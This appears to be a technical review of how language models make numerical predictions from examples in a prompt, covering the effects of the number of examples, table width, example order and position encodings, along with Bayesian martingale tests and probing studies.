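The last column of the table shows the effect of a deliberate attack, which an ordinary user does not risk by sorting a spreadsheet. The gradient search needs the model's weights and takes about ten seconds per question on a powerful GPU. The version in the table also uses the correct answer, but a version without it lowered Llama's score on WTQ nearly as much, to 0.26 instead of 0.22. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, whose weights are not public, the researchers used a trial-and-error search that made 30 requests per question. It lowered their scores to 0.63 and 0.60, barely below the worst of 20 random shuffles.

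## The number of examples and the number of variables

Giving a language model more examples usually makes its predictions more accurate, though the size of the gain depends on the model and on how the useful information is spread across the variables. The predictions should also become more stable, because one house sale among 300 should influence a predicted price less than one among three. The evidence that more examples improve stability is weaker, though, and a model can gain either benefit without the other.

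### Regression with 50 examples

Some language models were already good at regression in 2024, at least on easy problems. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (*From Words to Numbers*, 2024) gave 12 models 50 examples of an artificial relationship and asked for the output of a 51st case, repeating each test with 100 random seeds. In one task the examples listed three inputs, but only one of them affected the output. The mean absolute error was 0.14 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 0.12 for linear regression and 2.26 for GPT-4. Gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, had an error of 2.58, and a random forest had 5.32.

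An error of 0.14 is small for this data. The researchers drew the coefficient of the informative input at random between 0 and 100, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 40. They also rounded the inputs to two decimal places, which moves each one by 0.0025 on average. With an average coefficient of 50, the rounding alone would produce an error of about 0.125. So linear regression was about as accurate as the rounded data allowed, and Claude 3 Opus nearly matched it. The comparison with random forests is less impressive, because random forests approximate a straight line with steps and need more than 50 cases to do it well.

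To measure the effect of adding examples, Vacareanu and colleagues used regret, a measure from research on online learning, where a forecaster predicts one case at a time and sees the true value after each prediction. Regret is the forecaster's total error minus the total error of the best fixed rule, chosen with hindsight. If the best rule makes no errors, regret is the running total of the forecaster's errors, which is what the researchers calculated.

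How the total error grows with the number of examples, n, shows how fast the forecaster learns. If the error on the nth example stays the same, the total grows in proportion to n. If the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, the total grows like √n, and the forecaster needs four times as many examples to halve the error. If the error falls in proportion to 1/n, the total grows like log n, and the forecaster needs only twice as many examples to halve the error.

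Vacareanu and colleagues fitted a logarithm, a square root and a straight line to each model's total on seven datasets. For Claude 3 Opus, the logarithm fitted best on three datasets, the square root on three and the straight line on one. For the much smaller Mistral 7B, the straight line fitted best on six of the seven, so extra examples helped it little.

The dataset on which Claude 3 Opus had linear regret was a standard test function called Friedman #1:

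y = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄

The output of one dataset depends on five inputs, more than in any of the other six datasets. All seven language models in the comparison had linear regret on it, while gradient boosting had square-root regret, so the examples contained a pattern that could be learned. In a separate test, GPT-4 kept improving as the number of examples rose from 20 to 500.

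### Learning curves for random functions

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) measured the error with every number of examples from 0 to 49. It compared three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 with two reference methods on hundreds of random functions. The functions had one to four inputs, some were smooth and some jagged, and their outputs included added noise.

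One reference was Gaussian-process regression. This method assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, with a correlation that falls as the distance between the inputs grows. Its prediction is a weighted combination of all the known outputs. With a single known output y₁, whose input has a correlation of ρ with the new one, the prediction is

ρ × s²/(s² + n²) × y₁

Here s² is the variance of the function's values, which centre on zero, and n² is the variance of the noise. Akata and colleagues set the two variances equal, so with a correlation of 0.8 the method predicts 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times y₁, where the 0.8 accounts for distance and the 0.5 for noise. Because the researchers generated the functions from the same assumptions the method uses, no other method could have a lower expected error.

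The other baseline copied the output of the nearest example, including its noise. A model that only looked up similar cases in its prompt would do about equally well.

Qwen3's error generally approached the Gaussian process's as the number of examples grew, and stayed well below the copying rule's. The versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters had similar errors, both lower than the 8-billion version's. Other model families did worse. Llama-3.1-70B only occasionally had a lower error than the copying rule, and two Mistral models performed very poorly. The number of inputs, from one to four, made no noticeable difference to Qwen3's error.

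A model could beat the copying rule without learning the shape of the function, though. The paper gives a variance of 0.001 for both the function and the noise. With those settings, always answering 0 would give an MAE of about 0.036. Copying has the same error at best, when an example sits at exactly the same input, and an error of about 0.050 when the nearest example is far away. Even someone who knew the function exactly would have an error of 0.025 because of the noise. Always answering 0 also gives the same error with one input as with four, so the lack of a difference between them is weak evidence that Qwen3 handles four inputs well. Errors fell faster for smooth functions than for jagged ones, which is better evidence of learning because a constant answer could not produce that difference.

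### Five explanations for failure on tables

Real tables usually have more than four inputs. In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki reported that Claude Opus 4.6 classified rows well when a table had two columns, but no better than guessing when it had many. They sent the model a table of solved cases, the correct categories and a table of new cases in a single message, and asked it to classify all the new cases. The model could not run code or use any other tools.

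Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked which datasets Claude had memorised. For each dataset, they removed every case of one category from the examples and asked Claude to classify those cases. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot name a category it has never seen, so it scores zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer. They dropped four memorised datasets and four others on which no standard method could learn anything, leaving 11 of the original 19.

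They then tested five explanations, comparing Claude with eight standard methods. On their scale, 0 is the score for always choosing the most common category, and 1 is the score of the best standard method on the original data.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping categories | Move one category away from the others in five steps | Score still only about 0.4 when fully separated |
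| The layout of the table as text | Hide the correct answer in one of up to 60 columns | Near-perfect at most widths |
| Long decimals | Round inputs to 8, 4 or 1 decimal places | No change |
| Too many answers per request | Ask for all, half or a quarter of the answers at a time | Scores of 0.422, 0.412 and 0.407 |
| Too many columns | Re-express the data in 1 to 60 columns | Score fell as columns were added |

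For the last test, the researchers replaced the original columns with new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of all the originals. This let them vary the number of columns while keeping much of the information. The eight standard methods' scores stayed level or improved as columns were added, but Claude's fell. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common category.

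The correlation between Claude's score and the number of columns was only −0.21, partly because the datasets also differed in difficulty. The result was clearer in a second set of tests, which took 20 artificial patterns with two inputs, such as spirals and checkerboards, and expressed them in 4 to 64 columns in the same way. Claude's score again fell rapidly as columns were added, while the other methods held steady or improved. Any two of the 64 columns would normally have contained all the information, so the extra columns lowered Claude's score even though the model could have ignored them.

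With only two columns, Claude behaved much like a method that compares distances. Its answers matched those of a Gaussian process on 91.6% of test points and those of the nearest-example rule on 91.0%. With more columns, the closest of 252 versions of standard methods matched Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. Assuming that Claude followed one of these methods but guessed more often as columns were added improved the agreement by less than one percentage point.

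Asking Claude how it made its predictions did not establish what method it used. The rule it gave did not fit the data on 14 of the 20 two-column patterns, but its predictions were still largely right on four of those 14.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested wide tables with only one model and only categorical targets. Each request had a 60-second time limit, which left little room for long reasoning. By the paper's figures, even the smallest requests asked for at least seven answers, so the test of answers per request does not cover the ordinary case of asking for one. Garnelo works for Fundamental, a company that develops models for tables, and the paper recommends such models. An independent replication would therefore be useful, and the tests with artificial patterns are simple to repeat.

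### Why the results differ

The studies seem to contradict one another. Claude 3 Opus nearly matched linear regression in 2024, while a much newer Claude model failed on tables that standard methods handled easily. GPT-4 kept improving as the number of examples rose to 500, but in the Minnesota experiment GPT-4o-mini did no better with 500 examples than with 20. Ma and colleagues found large gains in accuracy with up to 100 examples.

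| Study | Model | Columns | Examples | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacareanu and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 3, only 1 relevant | 50 | Number | Nearly matched linear regression |
| Akata and colleagues | Qwen3 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 49 | Number | Error approached the lowest achievable |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 10, all relevant | 10, 20, 500 | Number | No clear gain from more examples |
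| Garnelo and Czarnecki | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 60 | 120 to 552 | Category | No better than guessing from about 16 columns |
| Ma and colleagues | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 to 30 | 0 to 100 | Number | Large gains, matching standard methods at 100 |

Differences between models explain part of this. GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and Akata and colleagues found wide gaps between model families on identical data. But such differences cannot explain why the last two rows differ, because those rows used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are successive versions.

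With real variable names, the median R² of the five models in Ma and colleagues' study rose from 0.346 with 5 examples to 0.849 with 50 and 0.865 with 100. Without the names, the median with 100 examples was about 0.82, only 0.04 lower. The models without names performed worse than TabPFN from 25 examples onwards, but they kept improving. Unlabelled columns, at least up to 30 of them, therefore do not by themselves stop a current model from learning.

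How the information is spread across the columns may matter more than the number of columns. In the 2024 test, one column determined the output and the other two were noise. When Garnelo and Czarnecki hid the answer in one of 60 columns, Claude found it. In the Minnesota data, the output depended on ten columns, none of which dominated, and in the random mixtures every column carried a little of the information. Real datasets often have a few columns that are much more informative than the rest, which would help explain the gains Ma and colleagues found. Language models may be good at finding a column that stands out but poor at combining many weak ones.

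This explanation is tentative. Vacareanu and colleagues varied how many columns mattered, for instance using one and then both columns of a two-column table, but results from two columns provide little evidence of how well models combine dozens of weak signals. Other differences could also contribute. Ma and colleagues asked for one prediction at a time, and a predicted number, unlike a category, can be roughly right.

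Adding examples keeps making prompts longer and models slower after the gains have levelled off. Going from 50 to 100 examples raised Ma and colleagues' median R² by only 0.016. In *RELISH* (2026), a study of methods for getting numerical predictions from language models, putting 128 examples in the prompt made the models about ten times slower. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take up 16 million tokens, far beyond the one-million-token limit of the Claude models they considered.

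### Smooth averages and erratic prompts

According to a common rule of thumb, accuracy levels off after four to eight examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, tested whether this holds for individual prompts. They drew 20 random examples, put them in a random order, and measured a model's accuracy with no examples, then with the first one, the first two and so on up to 20. They did this for five sets of examples and 20 orders of each set, using eight models and eight language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

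The average curves supported the rule, with most of the improvement coming within the first eight examples. But the curves for individual orders did not level off, and accuracy kept jumping erratically up to the twentieth example. The best number of examples for a given set and order could be anywhere from 1 to 20.

Averaging over example orders hides jumps in accuracy as examples are added. If accuracy under each order varies at random by 5 percentage points from one number of examples to the next, the average of 20 independent orders varies by only 5/√20, or about 1.1 points. A user with a single prompt still faces the 5-point variation. A smooth published curve shows how many examples are worth including on average, but not whether adding a ninth to a particular prompt will help.

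The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their order, because each step also put a new example last, just before the question. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that GPT-3 favoured the label of the last example, and a similar bias could cause many of the jumps.

On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single example to a prompt that had none could raise or lower accuracy considerably, depending on the example. This contradicts earlier advice that one example is better than none even if its label is random.

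Schoch and Ji also tried to use their measurements to choose better examples. They picked the six associated with the highest average accuracy and the six associated with the lowest. Both sets gave much steadier results than random examples when their order and number changed. However, random examples gave the highest accuracy whenever the prompt contained more than one example. The low-scoring set was steady because its examples had no effect on accuracy, which stayed at the level the model reached without examples.

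The largest of the eight models had 13 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2023 or earlier. Schoch and Ji expect the results to carry over to larger models because they were consistent across the sizes tested, but current models are much larger than any of those.

### Order effects with many worked solutions

Newer models accept far longer prompts, which leaves room for more examples. Earlier research on classification found that the order of the examples matters less as their number grows. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) reported the opposite for problems that require reasoning. They used up to 128 examples at a time, each containing a question, an answer and the steps between them.

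The effect of these examples on accuracy depended on the kind of model. Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, solved 66.2% of geometry problems correctly with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128. When the researchers turned its reasoning off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that does not reason at length, sometimes lost accuracy as the researchers added examples.

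To measure stability, Chung and colleagues put the same examples in five random orders and calculated the standard deviation of the accuracy. It stayed low on classification tasks but increased with the number of examples on reasoning tasks. They then repeated the measurement with a new set of examples and got these standard deviations, in percentage points. The geometry prompts had at most 90 examples.

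| Model and problems | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady increase, and Qwen3-14B shows none. A standard deviation calculated from five example orders is also very imprecise. It would have to grow about 2.5-fold for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and none of the four grew that much. The figures also include run-to-run noise, which could account for much of a standard deviation below one point.

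In another experiment, the researchers represented each worked solution as a point in a space where similar solutions lie close together, then ordered the solutions so that the path through the points turned either gently or sharply. Gentle turns should make the ideas progress more smoothly, as in a well-organised textbook. With 16 geometry examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the smooth order and 72.7% with the abrupt one, a gap of 7.7 points. With 128 examples, the gap was 0.6 points. On number theory, the gap grew slightly as the number of examples rose from 16 to 128, from 2.4 points to 3.2. For Qwen3-14B, the gap instead grew from 0.2 to 2.5 points on geometry and shrank from 6.1 to 0.9 on number theory.

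The smooth order was better in all eight comparisons, but its advantage grew with the number of examples in two cases and shrank in two. This is good evidence that order can still matter with many worked solutions, but it doesn't establish that order generally matters more as their number rises.

These tests count correct answers to mathematics problems, which is a different task from estimating a number from data. The Minnesota experiment is more relevant to estimation. In that experiment, more examples reduced the effect of reversing their order but did not always reduce the effect of renaming the variables, so extra examples may make a prediction more stable under some changes but not others.

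### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Adding examples can also make predictions worse when every example is correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, using prompts containing 32 labelled sentences. They altered some of the sentences and updated the labels to match. For instance, they changed the start of a sentence praising a film from "I can say" to "I can't say", and changed its label from positive to negative. The models then labelled unaltered sentences.

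Replacing all 32 examples with altered ones lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.2% to 66.0%, and that of Llama-2-7B from 96.4% to 56.9%. In some cases the models did worse than with no examples. Confusion about the task cannot explain these results, because every example came with an instruction to judge sentiment. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", lowered accuracy much less.

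Qiu and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the examples and the new cases. In a prompt full of negated sentences, apparent praise usually comes with a negative label, and the model applies this pattern to cases where it does not hold. Someone predicting the price of a family house could make a similar mistake by adding 30 accurate sales of small city flats to the prompt. A model that gave the flats as much weight as comparable houses would misjudge the price per square metre. Linear regression can also fail in this way if houses and flats follow different price patterns.

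The effect was much weaker in larger and newer models. In the sentiment test, the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected, but smaller models from the same families still lost accuracy. The researchers found a similar difference on logic puzzles when they added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled the premises without changing the correct answers. On the hardest puzzles, altering all eight examples lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 57.8% to 51.9%, but that of Qwen3.5-27B only from 87.1% to 86.6%.

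An incorrect example can even be more useful than a correct one. Chung and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write its own solutions to geometry problems, kept only those with wrong answers, and used them as examples. With 32 of these, the model solved 35.9% of new problems, compared with 22.2% when it was given the dataset's correct solutions. The standard deviation across example orders also fell from 8.1 points to 1.1. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from reasoning written in its own style because it can follow the steps more easily. For Qwen2.5-14B, the advantage with 32 examples was only 0.7 points.

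Good examples may not help a strong model on a familiar task. Gemma 4 31B solved 87.3% of the hardest logic puzzles with no examples and 85.9% with eight correct, unaltered ones.

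## Why presentation changes the prediction

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, so the same house sales listed in a different order are a different input, and the model has to learn during training that the order doesn't matter. Order enters the calculation at two known steps, and researchers have altered one of them directly. They know much less about why changing the wording or variable names affects the prediction.

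### From three sales to a predicted price

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a series of layers. Take the prompt from the first section, which lists sales at 240,000, 310,000 and 440,000 and then a fourth house without a price. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The program splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers that the model learned during training. At this stage, the token "310" has the same vector wherever it appears in the prompt.
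2. The model adds information about each token's position, called a position encoding. Some designs add a separate vector for each position. Rotary encoding (RoPE), a common alternative, rotates the vectors used to compare two tokens, so that the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are.
3. In each layer, every token receives information from other tokens through attention. The model computes a score sᵢⱼ for how relevant token j is to token i and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1: wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). Token i then receives an average of the other tokens' information, using these weights.
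4. A rule called the causal mask sets the score to minus infinity, and so the weight to zero, whenever token j comes after token i. The tokens of the first sale therefore receive nothing from the other two, while those of the third sale receive information from both.
5. After the last layer, the vector of the prompt's final token determines the logits, from which the program chooses the first token of the price. The later tokens follow in the same way.

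The order of the sales enters at step 2, through the position encoding, and at step 4, through the mask.

A simplified calculation shows how the order of the examples can change the prediction. Suppose the model predicted the fourth price by averaging the three known ones. With equal weights, the average is 330,000 in any order. Suppose instead that the position encoding gives whichever sale comes last twice the weight of each of the others (¼, ¼ and ½). The average is then 357,500 in the original order and 307,500 in reverse. A real model averages vectors, not prices, across many layers, but position can affect its result in the same way.

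### The mask as a second source of order

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that if a transformer had neither a position encoding nor a causal mask, shuffling the other tokens would not change its output at a given token. Such a model would handle language poorly, because it could not distinguish "the house cost more than the flat" from "the flat cost more than the house".

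A language model can still detect order when only the encoding is removed. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with the mask but no encoding. These models performed nearly as well as standard ones, and their internal states contained information about each token's position. Haviv and colleagues suggest that the mask lets a model infer how many tokens come before each one. For example, if each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first token gets a weight of 1/10 from the tenth token and 1/100 from the hundredth. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found positional information even in an untrained masked transformer with random weights.

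The mask may also make models more sensitive to the order of demonstrations. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) compared masked models with prefix models, in which every prompt token can receive information from every other. The masked models were more sensitive to order on film ratings and general-knowledge questions. The paper hypothesizes that the mask causes this difference, but the comparison does not rule out other differences between the models as the cause.

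Mathematical analysis suggests why some positions have more influence than others. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the mask favours early tokens more strongly with each layer, because their information reaches the end of the prompt both directly and through the tokens in between. Position encodings based on distance favour nearby tokens instead. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for each layer adding to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. It finds that the combined influence is often U-shaped, strongest at the beginning and end of the prompt.

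This matches the U-shaped attention that Liu and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B. But the match is only correlational evidence about what causes unstable predictions. A token can have a high attention weight and still contribute little to the answer.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Whatever the mechanism, there is a precise standard for how a model should treat exchangeable data such as the house sales. The model's own probabilities should be exchangeable too, so that a sequence of observations is equally probable in any order. If σ is a reordering, then

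P(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = P(z_σ(1), z_σ(2), …, z_σ(n))

Exchangeability is closely connected to Bayesian inference, in which a forecaster starts with a prior and updates it by the rules of probability as data arrive. Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster whose predictions are exchangeable for sequences of any length behaves as if it were doing this, treating the observations as independent draws from one unknown distribution.

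Exchangeability has a consequence that is easier to test, called the martingale property. Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

If a model generates the next few observations itself and adds them to its data, its forecast should stay the same on average, because those observations contain no new information.

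A coin shows 1 or 0 with an unknown bias. After n tosses with s ones, a Bayesian forecaster who initially considered every bias equally likely gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is a 1. After the tosses 0, 1, 1, this is 3/5. If the next toss is a 1, the forecast rises to 4/6, and if it is a 0, the forecast falls to 3/6. The weighted average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, so the martingale property holds. The order 1, 1, 0 also gives 3/5.

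A forecaster who uses the same formula but counts the latest toss twice would predict 4/6 after 0, 1, 1 but 3/6 after 1, 1, 0, so the forecast is not exchangeable. It also fails the martingale test. After 0, 1, 1, another 1 would change the forecast to 5/7 and a 0 would change it to 3/7, so the average next forecast is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 3/7 = 0.62, below the current 0.67.

A forecaster can pass the martingale test even if its forecasts depend on the order of the tosses. For example, a forecaster that starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new toss reaches 0.616 after 0, 1, 1 and 0.544 after 1, 1, 0. It still passes because a toss drawn from the current forecast p averages p, so the updated forecast also averages p. Passing the test therefore does not establish exchangeability, although failing it rules exchangeability out.

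### Testing language models with coin tosses

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the martingale property to test language models. In its example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial. The company asks a language model to generate results for the other 50 many times, and uses the average outcome to decide whether to continue the trial. If the generated patients change the model's forecast on average, violating the martingale property, the decision depends partly on information the model made up.

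In the simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues told the models that the data were independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, listed 20, 50 or 100 results, and had each model continue the list 200 times. They compared the average of the first half of each continuation with the average of the second half, and looked for relationships between successive tosses that a Bayesian forecaster would not produce. To allow for chance, they ran the same checks on continuations from a Bayesian model and calculated the range that contained 95% of its results.

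When the continuation was half as long as the original list, most models stayed within that range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the continuation was twice as long as the list. When it was ten times as long, Falck and colleagues could test only Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and both drifted steadily towards generating more ones.

The models did worse with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The prompt stated that the variance was 1 and the mean unknown. With 100 numbers and a true mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the martingale checks. GPT-3.5 passed, but its predictions were too narrow, with a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian forecaster's predictions must have a variance above 1, since uncertainty about the mean adds to the stated variance.

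Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their evidence supports this well if it means that the models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, do not follow Bayesian inference exactly. It gives little indication of how far a prediction moves when a user rearranges the demonstrations, because the experiment shuffled the original data before generating each continuation. The failures in long continuations may also occur because the model gradually drifts away from the task. If the chance of this is 1% at each step, the chance that it happens within 100 steps is 63%.

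Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, later found drift at the beginning instead. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers still in the prompt. In the example they analyse most closely, the probabilities of the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Despite this settling, Llama-3.1-8B's combined answers on a test of common sense were right on only 50% of the questions, compared with 78% when it answered each question once in the usual way. Starting the list of earlier answers with five that the model had given separately brought accuracy back to 78%.

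### Close to ideal on average, but not in a single order

A model can fail an exact test and still make predictions close to the ideal. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measure how far predictions are from that ideal. They argue that a model's average prediction over different example orders can be close to the Bayesian prediction, even though its prediction for any one order is not.

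They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If b is the ideal distribution and q the model's, then

KL(b ‖ q) = Σ b(y) log[b(y) / q(y)]

This is zero when the two are identical. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits. Let q_g be the model's prediction for order g, and let q̄ be the average of these predictions over all orders. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

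J = Σ b(y) [log q̄(y) − average over g of log q_g(y)]

The left side is the expected error from using one order at random. The first term on the right is the error after averaging the predictions over all orders, and J is the extra expected error from using only one. J is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

In the coin example, the ideal probability of another 1 is 0.6. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for one order and 0.7 for the other. The divergences from the ideal are 0.029 and 0.033 bits, which average 0.031. The average prediction is 0.6, which has zero divergence, so all of the 0.031 bits come from using a single order instead of averaging over both.

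The claim that language models are close to the ideal rests on measurements, because the equation holds for any model, good or bad. Chlon and colleagues gave two sizes of Qwen2.5 random sequences made up of either two or four different symbols and compared their predicted probabilities for the next symbol with those of a Bayesian forecaster. These are the divergences after 256 symbols, in bits.

| Model and task | One order | Average over orders |
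|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, two symbols | 0.020 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, two symbols | 0.011 | 0.0010 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four symbols | 0.039 | 0.0049 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, four symbols | 0.022 | 0.0046 |

Averaging removed roughly 80% to 90% of the error. This figure is approximate because the second column measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from q̄ to b. The errors were already modest with one order. For Qwen2.5-7B and two symbols, the predicted probability was off by about 4 percentage points on average.

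The average was less accurate with little data. In the four-symbol task, the 7B model's averaged prediction had a divergence of 0.116 bits after four observations, over 20 times the figure after 256. "Bayesian in expectation" therefore describes prompts with only a few demonstrations, which are common, less well than the table suggests.

Chlon and colleagues also tested a simple form of regression. They gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of digits with a noisy linear relationship and compared its expected value for the next output with the Bayesian one. The average difference was 0.46 with 25 pairs and 0.21 with 100, on a scale from 0 to 9. With two inputs and 25 examples, the model's expected values were slightly closer to forecasts that used at most one input than to forecasts that used both. With 100 examples, they were clearly closer to the forecasts that used both. These figures come from single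 prompts, so they don't show whether averaging over example orders would help with regression.

### Changing the positions but not the words

The strongest evidence that position encodings cause order effects comes from an experiment that altered them directly. Chlon and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-7B's weights and the prompt text the same and changed only the position numbers assigned to the tokens. These numbers normally count up from the start of the prompt to the end. In one condition, the numbers restarted at each demonstration, so the model still had the order of the tokens within a demonstration but no number showing which demonstration came first. The experiment used 64 sets of 16 observations, with each set tested in 16 orders.

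Restarting the count reduced the variance of the predictions across orders from 0.0051 to 0.00024, a factor of 21 (4.6 in standard deviation). It also made them slightly less accurate. The average log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct answer, rose from 0.616 to 0.636.

The particular change to the position numbers mattered, not just the disruption caused by unfamiliar numbers. In a second condition, the researchers shifted each demonstration's position numbers by a random amount. The log loss rose much more, to 0.683, but the variance across orders did not fall. If disruption alone made the model give similar answers whatever the order, the variance should have fallen here too.

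In a control task, the first demonstration determined the correct answer, so the model had to identify which demonstration came first. Restarting the position count in this task raised the log loss from 0.124 to 0.660. The model uses the same position information for other tasks where order matters, so removing it as a general fix would hurt performance on those tasks.

Chlon and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of coin flips, some with one of four types of position encoding and some with none. Without an encoding, the variance across orders was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, zero apart from rounding error. With an encoding, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that the position encoding, not the transformer architecture, makes the predictions depend on order.

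That conclusion goes too far for ordinary language models. The researchers designed the small transformers so that, without a positional encoding, order could not affect their predictions, which guaranteed zero variance. Haviv and colleagues had already shown that models with a causal mask learn positional information without any such encoding. The mask may also account for some of the variance left in Qwen2.5-7B after the position count restarted.

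Results from the small models also suggest that an encoding alone does not produce large order effects. These models' variance was thousands of times smaller than Qwen2.5-7B's, even though all four types of encoding gave them access to position. Order usually matters in the text Qwen was trained on, but never in the coin tosses that were the small models' only training data. The two tests differ in other ways, but most likely the encoding makes order effects possible and training determines their size.

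A simple calculation by Chlon and colleagues indicates how the effect should change with more data. If each of t observations contributes an equal share of the positional influence, the standard deviation across random orders is at most

Lσ / (2√(t − 1))

where σ measures how much the encodings of different positions vary and L how strongly the prediction responds to them. If both stay constant, this limit falls by a factor of about 7 between 10 and 500 observations. In the Minnesota experiment, reversing the demonstrations also mattered less with 500 than with 10. The formula covers random orders only, so it doesn't conflict with the large effects that Chen and colleagues found in lists of 2,000 texts, where they had deliberately grouped the categories.

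### The cost of one arbitrary order

Chlon and colleagues also measured how much worse predictions are on more realistic tasks when a user picks one order at random. The ideal distribution for these tasks is usually unknown, so they compared the log loss of a single order with that of a prediction averaged over several orders. If averaging lowers the log loss by d, it multiplies the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct answer by eᵈ.

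| Task | Reduction in log loss | Increase in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (MMLU), Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0023 | 0.2% |
| School mathematics as multiple choice (GSM8K) | 0.048 | 4.9% |
| Questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.104 per token | 11% |
| The same questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0098 per token | 1.0% |

The increases are relative, so an 11% increase would raise 50% to about 55.5%. The size of the increase depended heavily on the task and the model. With passages of evidence, it was ten times larger for Qwen than for Llama.

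Averaging predictions over 16 orders hardly changed accuracy. On the 1,200 MMLU questions, accuracy was 69.9% with a single order and 70.1% with the average, a difference that chance could easily explain. The probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across orders. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in all 16 orders, so most of the errors did not depend on the order.

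These results support the view that an arbitrary order often reduces average accuracy only slightly. They are less reassuring if you need one repeatable number, because log loss averages over many cases and measures probabilities, not the written answer. A shift of 1.6 percentage points usually leaves the most probable token unchanged. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a shift of about that size can turn 360,000 into 350,000, as in the house-price example in the first section.

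### What the model represents and what it writes

Some of the instability may arise at the last step, when the model turns its internal calculations into digits. Researchers can study this step with a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict a quantity from the language model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about that quantity.

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in "5.7 × 10² or 580". They compared the models' written answers with those of a probe trained on the models' internal vectors. They also fine-tuned the models on the task and tested the written answers again.

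| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | – | – |

Guessing would give 50%. All the models could compare two numbers in the same notation perfectly, so the difficulty came from combining the two notations.

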